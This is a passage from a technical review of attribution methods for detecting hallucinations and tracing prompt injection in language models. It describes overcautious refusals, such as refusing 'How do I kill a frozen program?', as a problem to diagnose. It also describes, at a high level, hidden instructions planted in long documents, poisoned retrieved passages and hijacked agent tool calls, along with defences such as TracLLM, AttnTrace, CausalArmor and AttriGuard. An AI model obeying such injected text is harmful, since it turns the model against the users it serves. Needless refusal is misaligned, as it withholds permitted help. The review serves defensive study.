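TPA had the best F1 score on all five models and the best AUROC on four, but only Mistral showed a large gain in both. The labels for Qwen3 came from Claude Opus 4.6 rather than people. Lu and colleagues checked Claude's judgements on 450 human-labelled responses and found them correct 82% of the time.

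The evaluation also included Dolly, a set of only 100 examples per model, on which TPA had the best AUROC for two of three models. Some of the competing results reported as AUROC are negative, which is impossible for that measure.

Without grouping by part of speech, TPA matched NoVo's F1 on Llama 2 7B and fell below it on the other two Llama models. Much of TPA's advantage therefore comes from the grouping, but it is less clear why. Absent parts of speech are scored as zero, so the classifier can detect which kinds of words a response contains. RAGTruth includes question answering, summarisation and converting structured data to text. If hallucination is more common in one of these tasks, a classifier could do well partly by recognising the task from the kinds of words in the response. A control with the same part-of-speech labels but no attribution scores would measure this effect.

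The learned patterns differ between models. For Llama 2 and Mistral, a low contribution from the documents to nouns was an important sign of hallucination, while the detector for Llama 3 relied more on prepositions. A high contribution from the final normalisation to numerals indicated hallucination in Llama 2 7B but correct answers in Llama 2 13B. TPA therefore needs retraining for each model. As implemented, it took about 20 seconds per response on one graphics processor.

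### What the seven terms measure

The exact sum is no evidence that the individual terms are correct. If one replaced every intermediate probability in the "1931" example with a random number, the changes would still add up to 0.80, because the random numbers would cancel.

TPA credits each component only with the immediate change in the probed probability, so its scores don't measure causal effects. The feed-forward step in layer 1 received 0.05, but it may have supplied information that the attention step in layer 2 needed to add its 0.30. Switching off the feed-forward step could then lower the final probability by much more than 0.05.

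Lu and colleagues tested the effect of removing each source's scores from the classifier's input. Removing the scores for the documents or the feed-forward networks consistently reduced F1, by as much as 3.01% on Llama 2 7B, and removing those for the final normalisation reduced it by 5.83% on Llama 3 8B. The scores therefore help predict hallucination, but a causal test would have to change the components in the language model, which these tests left unchanged.

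The split among the text sources has further problems. It uses raw attention weights, so an attention sink can receive credit even if its value vector adds almost nothing. The paper's notation puts the question first in the prompt, so weight on a sink at the first token would count as a contribution from the question. When earlier layers have moved document information to later positions and a head attends to it there, TPA credits the tokens at those positions rather than the document tokens it came from.

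The formula for splitting credit among heads adds another distortion. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, as in Llama 2 7B, and only one affects the logit of the written token, adding 1 to it. Its share is $e/(e + 31)$, or 8%. The other 92% goes to heads that added nothing. Lu and colleagues chose the exponential form because a direct proportional split becomes unstable when the heads' effects nearly cancel. But when the effects are small, the result is close to a plain average of attention over all heads, which was unreliable in AT2's tests.

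The term for final normalisation depends heavily on the choice of probe. The model normalises its last vector before computing logits, but the probe does not. Normalisation can rescale the logits and so make the same preference look much stronger. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the unnormalised vector gives them logits of 0.2 and 0, so the first has a probability of 0.55. If normalisation multiplies both logits by 10, that probability rises to 0.88. TPA would attribute the increase of 0.33 to normalisation, although the earlier layers had already determined which token was ahead.

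If the unnormalised logits were small, each of the tens of thousands of candidate words would get a probability close to zero, and nearly all of the final probability would be attributed to normalisation. The normalisation term would then mostly measure the model's confidence in the word it produced. If the probe applied the final normalisation at every step, the last probed value would equal the real output probability, so normalisation would disappear as a seventh source and its credit would move to the other six. The term can still be useful to a classifier, but its importance to the classifier is not evidence that normalisation causes hallucination.

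### When reliance on the documents misleads

Even an accurate measure of reliance on the documents would be an imperfect sign of hallucination because, as with ContextCite, facts that come from the model's training rather than the documents can cause false alarms.

These false alarms matter because supported words usually far outnumber unsupported ones. Suppose 10% of the names and numbers in a set of answers are unsupported. If the documents contribute little to 80% of these and to 30% of the supported ones, only 23% of the names and numbers with a low document contribution are unsupported. Grouping words by part of speech keeps words like "the" from adding to the false alarms, but it cannot distinguish an invented date from a correct one the model learned in training.

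An error copied from a document, by contrast, looks well supported. Lu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the documents are correct. Their definition of hallucination does cover a model that is asked when one museum opened and gives the date for another museum in the same document. This answer contradicts the retrieved text, yet the date depends heavily on it. Contribution scores measure how strongly the answer depends on the text, but checking whether the model used the text correctly requires reading it.

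Experiments on models that process images provide some evidence that reliance on the input affects hallucination. The method in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers at every step to increase the relevance of image tokens, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised the image's share of relevance from 0.10 to 0.17 and average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs from 79.8% to 87.9%. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects present.

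This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internal state and it then made errors less often. However, adjusting keys and values in every layer may affect more than the model's reliance on the image, and the result may not apply to retrieved text.

### Detectors without attribution

The entropy of the next-token probabilities is a much simpler signal that can detect the start of many hallucinations. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, computed it for RAGTruth responses from four Llama 2 and Mistral models. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from ordinary tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the same passage was only slightly above 0.5.

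This may be because the first invented word makes the next ones easy to predict. A model may spread probability across many names, but after writing "Marie" it may give "Curie" a high probability. Attribution to the prefix could help by linking the later words to the first one. TPA loses this information when it averages over all nouns or numerals in a response. Entropy's accuracy on first tokens also varied greatly between responses, which limits its use as a warning.

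In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to mark errors from the text alone. Four language models first identified incorrect passages in GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems. Min and colleagues combined these judgements into a score for each token and trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict it. Hallucinated tokens are rare, so the training gave them extra weight.

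The table compares two of these detectors with an untrained model and with QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. F1 measures how well each found the wrong tokens in flawed solutions. The last column gives the share of tokens each left unmarked in correct solutions.

| Detector | F1, Math-500 | F1, AIME 2025 | Unmarked when correct, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, untrained | 0.10 | 0.06 | 96% |
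| QwQ-32B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 99% |
| Trained detector, 0.6B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 89% |
| Trained detector, 8B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 96% |

The smallest trained detector found errors better than QwQ-32B, but it wrongly marked 11% of the tokens in correct AIME solutions. Larger detectors made fewer of these mistakes, but their F1 on Math-500 was hardly better. GPT-5 and o3 labelled the test data, so the scores measure agreement with those models.

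Unlike TPA, these detectors mark individual tokens and need no access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, but they don't show what led to an error. Their scores can't be compared with TPA's, because a wrong step in a proof is a different kind of error from a claim that contradicts a document.

Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on the same training data as Lookback Lens to judge from the text whether the context supports a passage. On marked passages from the task left out of training, DeBERTa's AUROC was 0.551 for summaries and 0.710 for answers, compared with 0.853 and 0.820 for Lookback Lens. Attention ratios were therefore the better basis for a detector when only a few thousand labelled responses were available. When a text-based model trained on about 731,000 examples was used to guide the XSum summaries, 59.0% were correct, slightly more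 than the 58.6% with Lookback Lens.

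## TracLLM: tracing an unsafe output to the text that caused it

Language models often read text that their users did not write, such as web pages, emails and retrieved documents. If someone has hidden an instruction in that text, the model may follow it, a problem known as prompt injection. The instruction may be a single sentence in a document of 20,000 words. Context traceback is the task of finding the passages that led to a given output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a traceback method for long contexts.

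Investigators use traceback after someone has noticed a bad output, so they can wait several minutes for the result. A defence that blocks actions live has to check every risky action within seconds and rarely stop a legitimate one. Wang and colleagues recommend TracLLM only where speed is not the main concern.

### Searching by repeated division

TracLLM splits the context into passages of, say, 100 words and searches for the $K$ passages that contributed most to the output:

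1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups of passages.
2. Score each group with an existing attribution method, such as Shapley values.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

With 1,024 passages and $K = 5$, TracLLM first forms 8 groups of 128 passages. It keeps five groups, splits them into 10 groups of 64, and repeats this with groups of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. It therefore scores 8 + 7 × 10 = 78 groups instead of 1,024 passages. The table shows the approximate number of model runs.

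| Scoring method | Scoring every passage | TracLLM's search |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,025 | 86 |
| Shapley values from 20 orderings | 20,480 | 1,560 |

The runs also become shorter because discarded groups no longer appear in the prompt. For each ordering, the model processes about 525,000 passages in total with Shapley sampling over single passages. With TracLLM's search, it processes about 11,600, or about 45 times fewer.

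Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases. In one, the output appears only if all the responsible passages are present. In the other, any one of them is enough to produce it. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a $K$ at least as large as the number of responsible passages. Groups without a responsible passage then score zero and all others score above zero, so the search never discards a group that contains one.

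The guarantee does not cover mixtures of the two cases. Suppose an answer needs fact A and either B or C. If A and B fall into the same group, that group is sufficient by itself. The group with C then scores zero, and the search may discard it.

TracLLM estimates Shapley values from 20 orderings and averages only the highest 20% of each group's contributions. This helps when an output depends on several passages together. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together imply that Alice is taller than Charlie. Whichever passage comes second in an ordering completes the inference and is assigned the whole contribution, so a plain average halves both scores. Averaging only the highest contributions avoids this, but the scores no longer add up to the total change. In one test, the adjustment raised precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90.

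TracLLM also repeats the search with leave-one-out scores and with single-passage scores, which measure how probable the output is when the model is given only the group being scored. It then uses each passage's highest score from the three searches. In total, 1,024 passages require about 1,720 runs.

### AttnTrace: traceback from attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights instead of changes in probability. It starts from the plain average over all heads, layers and output tokens, which was unreliable in earlier tests, and changes it in two ways.

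First, AttnTrace scores a passage by the average attention weight of its five highest-weighted tokens, rather than of all its tokens. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. These tokens resemble the attention sinks that cause errors in other methods, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses them to collect information about the surrounding sentence.

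The second change deals with repeated text. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so if five tokens match the head's query equally well, each can receive at most 0.2. AttnTrace draws 30 random samples of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the scores. On average, a sample contains two of five copies, in which case each copy can receive up to 0.5.

For closed models such as GPT-5, AttnTrace gives the context and the output to a small open model and uses that model's attention. Wang and colleagues tested this on an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden request for a positive review and had received a favourable one from GPT-4o-mini. With Llama 3.1 8B as the open model, AttnTrace took 36 seconds and ranked the passage containing the request first.

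### Accuracy and running time

Both papers test whether a method can find text that the researchers planted. In one test, they inserted an instruction at five places in documents averaging 11,000 words, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. In another, they planted five false documents for each question, and the model answered from 50 retrieved passages. Each method then selected five passages. The table shows precision (the share of those passages that contained planted text) and the time per output for Llama 3.1 8B.

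| Method | Precision, hidden instructions | Seconds | Precision, false documents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.68 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Single-passage scores | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
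| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate method in both tests and much faster than TracLLM. On hidden instructions, recall (the share of planted passages found) was 0.77 for TracLLM and 0.81 for AttnTrace. Recall could hardly have been higher, because each method could select only five passages and some instructions ran across two, so there could be more than five to find.

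Leave-one-out failed because removing one copy of an instruction left the other four in place. Scoring each passage alone worked as well as TracLLM on hidden instructions and took a hundredth of the time. It worked because each copy was enough to produce the wrong answer by itself. TracLLM's extra computation is worthwhile when passages produce the wrong answer only in combination. In a test with two such passages and GPT-4o-mini, TracLLM found 95% of the planted text, compared with 14% for single-passage scores.

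The Shapley sampling in the table used 5 orderings for hidden instructions, so it took about as long as TracLLM. With 20 orderings, its precision rose to 0.95, but it took 1,876 seconds. The search therefore mainly saves time, and it saves more on longer texts. Wang and colleagues estimated that TracLLM was 18 times as fast at 40,000 words.

AT2 outperformed average attention on hidden instructions but did worse on false documents, so its learned coefficients may not transfer to every kind of task.

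Labels based on planted text are more reliable than the grammatical labels Arras and colleagues used, because the model gave the answer that the planted text was meant to produce. The labels still don't show which of the five copies the model relied on. Removing the passages is a more direct test. With three copies planted, the model gave the wrong answer in 77% of cases. That fell to 3% after the researchers removed the five passages that TracLLM identified.

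TracLLM always returns $K$ passages, even if the model produced the output from memory. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this case by measuring how probable the output is without any context.

### Attention Tracker: an alarm without a location

Some detectors only flag a problem, including routing-based detectors of harmful requests and the detector in *Attention Tracker* (2024). The latter relies on what the paper calls the distraction effect, in which certain attention heads shift their weight away from the user's instruction when a prompt contains a hidden instruction. The detector reads these weights during the model's ordinary run, so it doesn't need an extra run.

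Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the score in the detector's public code as

$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}$$

$A_h(I)$ and $A_h(D)$ are the total attention weights in head $h$ from the last token of the prompt to the instruction and to the data. $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of heads whose scores clearly separated clean from attacked prompts in training examples. If the heads give 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to the data, the score is 0.75. If a hidden instruction reverses these weights, the score falls to 0.25. The detector raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold.

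The original paper reported that the chosen heads also worked on new kinds of data. Kawasaki and Lee tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use software tools to carry out tasks such as banking. For most of the five models, detection was close to guessing, although the test had only 51 samples. They attribute this to the tools' long, structured outputs. Because the score uses total attention, a long output may lower the score simply by containing more tokens. A trained classifier that weighted every head separately did better on agent benchmarks, but did poorly on AgentDojo when trained on other data.

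Traceback can make hidden instructions easier to detect in long documents. When Wang and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest in each document, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95 for the basic type of hidden instruction. However, AttnTrace needs the model's response, so this combination cannot detect an instruction before the model answers.

### Attributing an agent's tool calls

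An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or paying bills. Each action is a tool call, a short piece of text that names the tool and its settings. A defence can attribute this text to parts of the input before the software executes it.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this with leave-one-out scores. When an agent proposes a risky call, a smaller model measures how much the call's log-probability per token falls without the user's request ($\Delta_U$) and without each piece of outside content ($\Delta_S$). The defence flags any piece for which

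$$\Delta_S > \Delta_U - \tau$$

where $\tau$ is normally zero. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent proposes a payment. If removing the request lowers the score by 0.1 and removing the email lowers it by 2, the defence flags the email. Another model then removes any instructions from the email, and the agent chooses again.

With Gemini 3 Pro on AgentDojo, CausalArmor reduced the success rates of three types of attack from 5–9% to about 0.1% or less. Without attacks, it made the agent take 22% longer and lowered its task completion rate from 92.8% to 86.6%.

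Outside content can also score high for legitimate reasons. If a user asks an agent to pay an attached invoice, only the invoice contains the account number, so removing the invoice may change the agent's tool call more than removing the request. Leave-one-out can't distinguish text that supplies information from text that contains instructions.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two, and it has the fullest published tests of overhead. A second model rewrites outside content to keep its facts but remove its commands. For example, a direct order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for sending it. The agent then repeats its latest step with the rewritten content, while its earlier actions stay fixed. If it proposes the same call again, the software executes the original call. If the settings differ, a language model judges whether the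 original call still serves the user's task. Otherwise the defence blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with that task.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo. Attack success is an average over four attack types, and the times come from runs with one of them.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard |
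|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without attacks | 57.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Seconds per task | 11.5 | 32.4 | 14.2 | 41.2 |

AttriGuard therefore roughly tripled the running time. The higher completion rate on Gemini may come from ordinary variation between runs, or from an instruction that He and colleagues added to make the agent group its calls. It is probably not a benefit of blocking calls. He and colleagues left out cases in which the user lets outside text decide the action entirely, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file".

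Neither paper reports how often its defence wrongly flags a legitimate call. The task completion rate is only a rough substitute, because errors accumulate over a task. If a defence wrongly blocks 2% of calls and each block ruins the task, a task with 18 calls fails about 30% of the time. AttriGuard lowered Llama's completion rate by about 20% on travel tasks, which needed up to 18 calls. He et al. attribute the drop to legitimate calls that changed between the two runs.

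*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution only to select which text to check. It finds the parts of the context that receive the most attention from the agent's action, and a second language model checks them against written rules. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks fell only from 73% to 71%. The second model can identify instructions that belong to the user's task, which isn't possible from an attribution score.

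Good results on fixed sets of attacks overstate the protection that any of these defences gives against attackers who adapt to it.

### Compliant replies and refusals

Attribution can also show which words in a request make a model more likely to comply or refuse. According to *Dagger Behind Smile* (2025), the defence Token Highlighter (2024) finds the prompt tokens with the largest gradients for a fixed compliant reply, such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and shrinks their embeddings. Because the reply is fixed, the defence can compute these gradients before the model generates any text, using one forward and one backward pass.

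The same approach could help explain needless refusals. Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a frozen program?" An investigator could score each word by how much it contributes to the log-probability of the refusal minus that of a compliant reply. A high score for "kill" would suggest that the model reacted to the word rather than to the request as a whole. The investigator could test this by replacing "kill" with "close" and running the model again.

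## InnerExpert: detecting hallucination from expert routing

InnerExpert scores each generated token for hallucination, using signals from the routers and experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano introduced it in August 2026 in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, and knew of no earlier work that used these signals to detect hallucination in text. Like TPA, it passes internal quantities to a trained classifier, but it does not divide credit among sources.

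### Why routing might carry information about error

One possible sign of error is an unsure router. Suppose a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its entropy is

$$-0.97 \ln 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01 = 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17$$

If the router gives each of four experts a weight of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four experts. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that high entropy may indicate that the model knows too little about the input.

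Another possible sign is disagreement between the selected experts. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026), which varies the number of experts per token, points out that a router can strongly favour a few experts whose outputs still disagree. Router entropy would not detect this disagreement.

Neither sign is conclusive. A router may give two experts similar scores because both would do equally well. Training also does little to make the scores reflect uncertainty. As *When Are Experts Misrouted?* explains, the training loss depends only on the experts that ran, so the router gets no signal about whether others would have predicted the next token better.

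That paper compared the router's choice with 32 sampled alternatives for each token in correct mathematical solutions. In OLMoE, the router's choice was the best of the 33 for 43% of the tokens that the alternatives predicted confidently, but for only 6.4% of tokens to which they gave an average probability of 0.5 or less. Poor routing and uncertain predictions therefore tend to occur together. But a router can also choose badly when its entropy is low. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) finds that standard routing gives too little priority to the experts that hold knowledge of rare facts, and that running more of them makes answers more accurate.

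Fonseca and colleagues base the link between routing and uncertainty largely on an image study, *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues, 2025). The study combined two complete networks, one trained on urban traffic scenes and the other on highways. On unfamiliar scenes, the mixture's uncertainty estimates were better by most measures than those from a plain average of the two networks. However, the entropy of the component that weighted the networks hardly differed between familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

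The comparison with language models is also loose. In Pavlitska and colleagues' work, each expert labels every pixel independently, so if two experts disagree, at least one is wrong. Experts in a language model contribute vectors to a sum, and two different vectors may add different information.

### Eight signals and a classifier

InnerExpert computes eight kinds of signal in each layer for every generated token. Six come from the mixture-of-experts design.

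| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Router entropy | How evenly the router spreads probability over the experts |
| Expert hidden score | How varied each selected expert's outputs have been so far, averaged with the router's weights |
| Expert similarity | How closely the selected experts' output vectors agree |
| Expert usage | Each expert's share of the routing weight so far |
| Gini impurity | How evenly the answer so far has used the experts |
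| Inverse Herfindahl index | The effective number of experts used so far |

The formula for expert similarity is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in S} g_i \, g_j \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $S$ is the set of selected experts, $g_i$ the router's probability for expert $i$ and $e_i$ that expert's output. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the router selects two experts with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.24. The score is 0.77 if their outputs point the same way and 0.47 if they are unrelated. But if the router gives the two experts only 0.25 each, the score is 0.25 even when they agree perfectly. A low score can therefore mean a flat router instead of disagreement.

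The last two signals in the table summarise expert usage. If $u_i$ is the share of expert $i$, the Gini impurity is $1 - \sum_i u_i^2$ and the inverse Herfindahl index is $1 / \sum_i u_i^2$. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.48 and 1.9, while four equal shares give 0.75 and 4. Both formulas use the same sum, so they rank tokens identically within a layer, and neither adds information beyond the usage shares.

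These running totals also depend on a token's position. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts in each layer for each token, so the effective number of experts cannot exceed 8 at the first token but can rise well above 8 at later tokens. A classifier could use this number to estimate how long the answer is.

The two standard signals, which any transformer can provide, come from an earlier detector called LLM-Check. The hidden-state score measures how varied the model's internal vectors have been so far, and low values tend to accompany confident text. The attention score adds up the logarithms of each answer token's attention weight on itself, separately for each head.

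For each token, the classifier receives 1,360 numbers from OLMoE or 4,470 from Gemma. OLMoE's numbers include 1,024 usage shares, one for each expert in each of 16 layers. Fonseca and colleagues tried five types of classifier, including logistic regression, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. An answer's score is the highest score of any token in it.

InnerExpert flags generated tokens as possible hallucinations but does not show which words in the prompt led to them. For example, when asked which luxury cruise ship had suffered a norovirus outbreak, Gemma wrongly named the Celebrity Eclipse instead of the Queen Mary 2. Flagging "Celebrity Eclipse" would locate the error in the answer. To find which words in the question led to it, an investigator could use the flagged token as the target of an attribution method such as AttnLRP.

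### Training data and labels

The training questions come from RealTime QA, a platform that regularly publishes questions about current events with supporting passages. Fonseca and colleagues used 2,318 questions from January 2024 to December 2025. The two host models were OLMoE-1B-7B and Gemma-4-26B, which runs 8 of its 128 routed experts per token, plus one shared expert. Each model answered every question in at most 65 tokens, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it.

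A third language model, GLM-5.1, received each question, passage and answer, and listed any words in the answer that were unsupported or invented. Every token that overlapped with those words counted as hallucinated. The labels therefore measure whether the reference passage supports the answer, even when the model wrote the answer without seeing the passage.

This standard can count true answers as hallucinations. One passage reported that the director of "Barbie" had won an award but did not name her. Given the passage, Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but the judge labelled the answer as hallucinated.

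One person labelled 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 173 (86.5%). They disagreed on 20 of the 100 answers that the judge called hallucinated and 7 of the 100 that it called sound. On half of the sample, the judge had disagreed with a cruder method based on text overlap, so its agreement with people may be higher on typical answers. The check covered whole answers, not the words that the judge marked, so it gives little support to the token labels. The judge, GLM-5.1, also labelled the test answers, so a classifier can gain accuracy by learning the judge's biases.

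### Results on five datasets

The test questions came from RealTime QA in the first half of 2026 and from four other question-answering datasets. The table gives average AUROC. HaluNet is a trained detector that uses output probabilities and hidden states, and Semantic Energy compares five sampled answers. Both score only whole answers.

| Method | OLMoE, tokens | OLMoE, answers | Gemma, tokens | Gemma, answers |
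|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert, XGBoost | 0.736 | 0.882 | 0.753 | 0.912 |
| InnerExpert, logistic regression | 0.762 | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.892 |
| HaluNet | – | 0.851 | – | 0.901 |
| Semantic Energy | – | 0.866 | – | 0.475 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.639 | 0.381 | 0.541 | 0.604 |

InnerExpert was much better than output entropy at finding hallucinated tokens, but its lead over HaluNet on whole answers was small. HaluNet had no public code, so Fonseca and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, and the original might perform differently.

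The lead on OLMoE also rests on very few sound answers. The judge found only 19 to 22 among the 400 answers in each of three datasets, so a single sound answer can move the AUROC by about 0.05. In the other two datasets, which each had more than 90 sound answers, HaluNet outperformed InnerExpert with XGBoost, scoring 0.953 against 0.928 on RealTime QA and 0.881 against 0.786 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

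A working detector also needs an alarm threshold, which was chosen using the same answers that the final classifier had trained on. XGBoost had the best AUROC on whole answers, but its average F1 score for Gemma's answers was only 0.553, compared with 0.849 for the small neural network. For single tokens, XGBoost's F1 was 0.782 on RealTime QA but between 0.116 and 0.175 on the other datasets. This is probably because XGBoost gave its training answers more extreme scores than it gives new ones.

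### The signals one at a time

Fonseca and colleagues also tested each signal without the classifier. The table gives average AUROC for most of them. Expert entropy is apparently the entropy of the usage shares, unlike router entropy, which describes one routing decision.

| Signal | OLMoE, tokens | OLMoE, answers | Gemma, tokens | Gemma, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.574 | 0.565 | 0.446 | 0.327 |
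| Expert similarity | 0.442 | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.717 |
| Expert hidden score | 0.640 | 0.693 | 0.466 | 0.722 |
| Expert entropy | 0.574 | 0.613 | 0.591 | 0.884 |
| Inverse Herfindahl index | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.602 | 0.784 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.605 | 0.817 | 0.551 | 0.722 |
| Attention score | 0.303 | 0.748 | 0.313 | 0.799 |

Router entropy was barely better than chance on OLMoE. On Gemma, hallucinated answers usually had lower router entropy than sound ones (AUROC 0.327 for whole answers), the opposite of what the theory predicts. Reversing the signal would raise the AUROC to 0.673 on Gemma but make it worse than chance on OLMoE. The direction of the link between expert similarity and hallucination also differs between the two models. Router entropy and expert similarity are therefore among the least reliable signals, although they are the closest to the original reasoning, which links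 hallucination to router uncertainty and disagreement between experts.

The attention score for tokens was below 0.5 on every dataset for both models. If reversed, it would average about 0.70 on OLMoE and 0.69 on Gemma, higher than any routing signal alone. Each new token adds a negative number to this score, so it falls as an answer gets longer. The result may mean only that hallucinated tokens tend to come late or in long answers.

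The published experiments don't include a classifier trained without the routing signals, so we can't tell how much routing adds. For whole answers on OLMoE, the full XGBoost classifier beat the best single routing signal by 0.19, but it beat the hidden-state score by only 0.065. Much of that smaller gain might come from combining the two standard signals across all layers and heads.

### Was there a passage in the prompt?

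The training design offers the classifier a shortcut, because answers written without a passage were much more often hallucinated.

| Model | Hallucinated without the passage | Hallucinated with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 99.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemma | 85.4% | 13.3% |

Consider a trivial detector that flags every answer written without a passage. Among Gemma's training answers, it would flag 86.5% of the hallucinated ones and 14.4% of the sound ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

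$$\frac{1 + 0.865 - 0.144}{2} = 0.86$$

The same calculation for OLMoE gives 0.80. A detector could therefore reach a high AUROC on such data without distinguishing good answers from bad ones written under the same conditions. Such a detector would be useless in practice, since whoever runs the system already knows whether the prompt contains a passage.

InnerExpert collects signals only from generated tokens, but those tokens can still indicate whether the model was given a passage, because attention carries information from the passage into the routers' input vectors. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) finds that similar vectors receive similar router scores, so routing can reflect many properties of the text besides the model's confidence. Answer length is another clue. When asked what share of US adults had received the latest Covid-19 vaccine, Gemma wrote only "19%" with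 the passage but a long explanation without it.

It is unclear how much the shortcut affects the test results. The main text of InnerExpert says that three of the five test datasets had no passages. If so, the shortcut cannot explain the high scores on those three, such as 0.974 on Gemma's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But an appendix table lists 200 prompts with evidence for each of those datasets, and its totals match the number of labelled answers. The appendix also says that the evidence for two of them was the reference answer itself. If the appendix is right, half of the prompts in those two tests contained the correct answer.

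InnerExpert's comparison with HaluNet is fairer than its comparison with untrained methods such as Semantic Energy, because HaluNet was trained on the same answers and could have learned the same shortcut. Measuring AUROC separately for answers with and without a passage would largely settle whether the shortcut affects the results. There are enough data for this test, since Gemma produced hundreds of sound and hallucinated training answers under both conditions.

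The shortcut could also inflate the token results, because tokens from answers without a passage are more often hallucinated. A better test of whether InnerExpert locates errors would compare tokens only within the same answer.

### The cost of a single pass

InnerExpert needs no additional answers from the model, but it slows generation. OLMoE took 1.15 seconds to write 100 tokens without a detector and 3.50 seconds with InnerExpert, about three times as long. Gemma's time rose from 3.83 to 9.38 seconds, a factor of about 2.5. Memory use rose by only about 3%. Semantic Energy took about six times as long as plain generation on both models, while HaluNet added 10% or less to the time.

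Extracting the signals takes up most of the time InnerExpert adds. Standard software returns only the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so Fonseca and colleagues modified it to save each output separately. The two hidden scores then require a matrix calculation over all the text generated so far. The reported time for each routing signal includes the time taken to extract the whole set, so router entropy appears as slow as the rest. Computing it alone should take almost no time, because the router has already produced the scores it uses.

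### Other evidence on routing and uncertainty

No other group appears to have replicated InnerExpert. The closest independent test is *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026), which tested whether a model's internal state distinguishes correct from incorrect reasoning steps. It used 290 pairs of solutions, each pair containing a correct and an incorrect version of a step in the same problem. This design removes the shortcut in InnerExpert's data, because neither version has a supporting passage. A logistic regression on the router logits of one layer reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 across eight models. The table compares sources of information for Gemma-4-26B.

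| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the step | 0.743 |
| Weights of the selected experts | 0.792 |
| Router logits | 0.868 |
| Residual stream after the layer | 0.893 |
| Vector entering the router | 0.901 |

Routing therefore carries information about errors, at least in reasoning steps that the model is asked to check. But the vector entering the router worked better for detecting them. The router logits are a linear function of that vector, so they cannot contain information it lacks, and keeping only the weights of the selected experts loses more. InnerExpert's usage shares also leave out the scores of unselected experts, although its router entropy depends on the scores of all experts.

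Routing's advantage over the text itself is less certain. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-30B, Du and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.777 for routing and 0.795 for text. They also changed the routing to see whether the model's judgements changed with it, which tests causation rather than detection.

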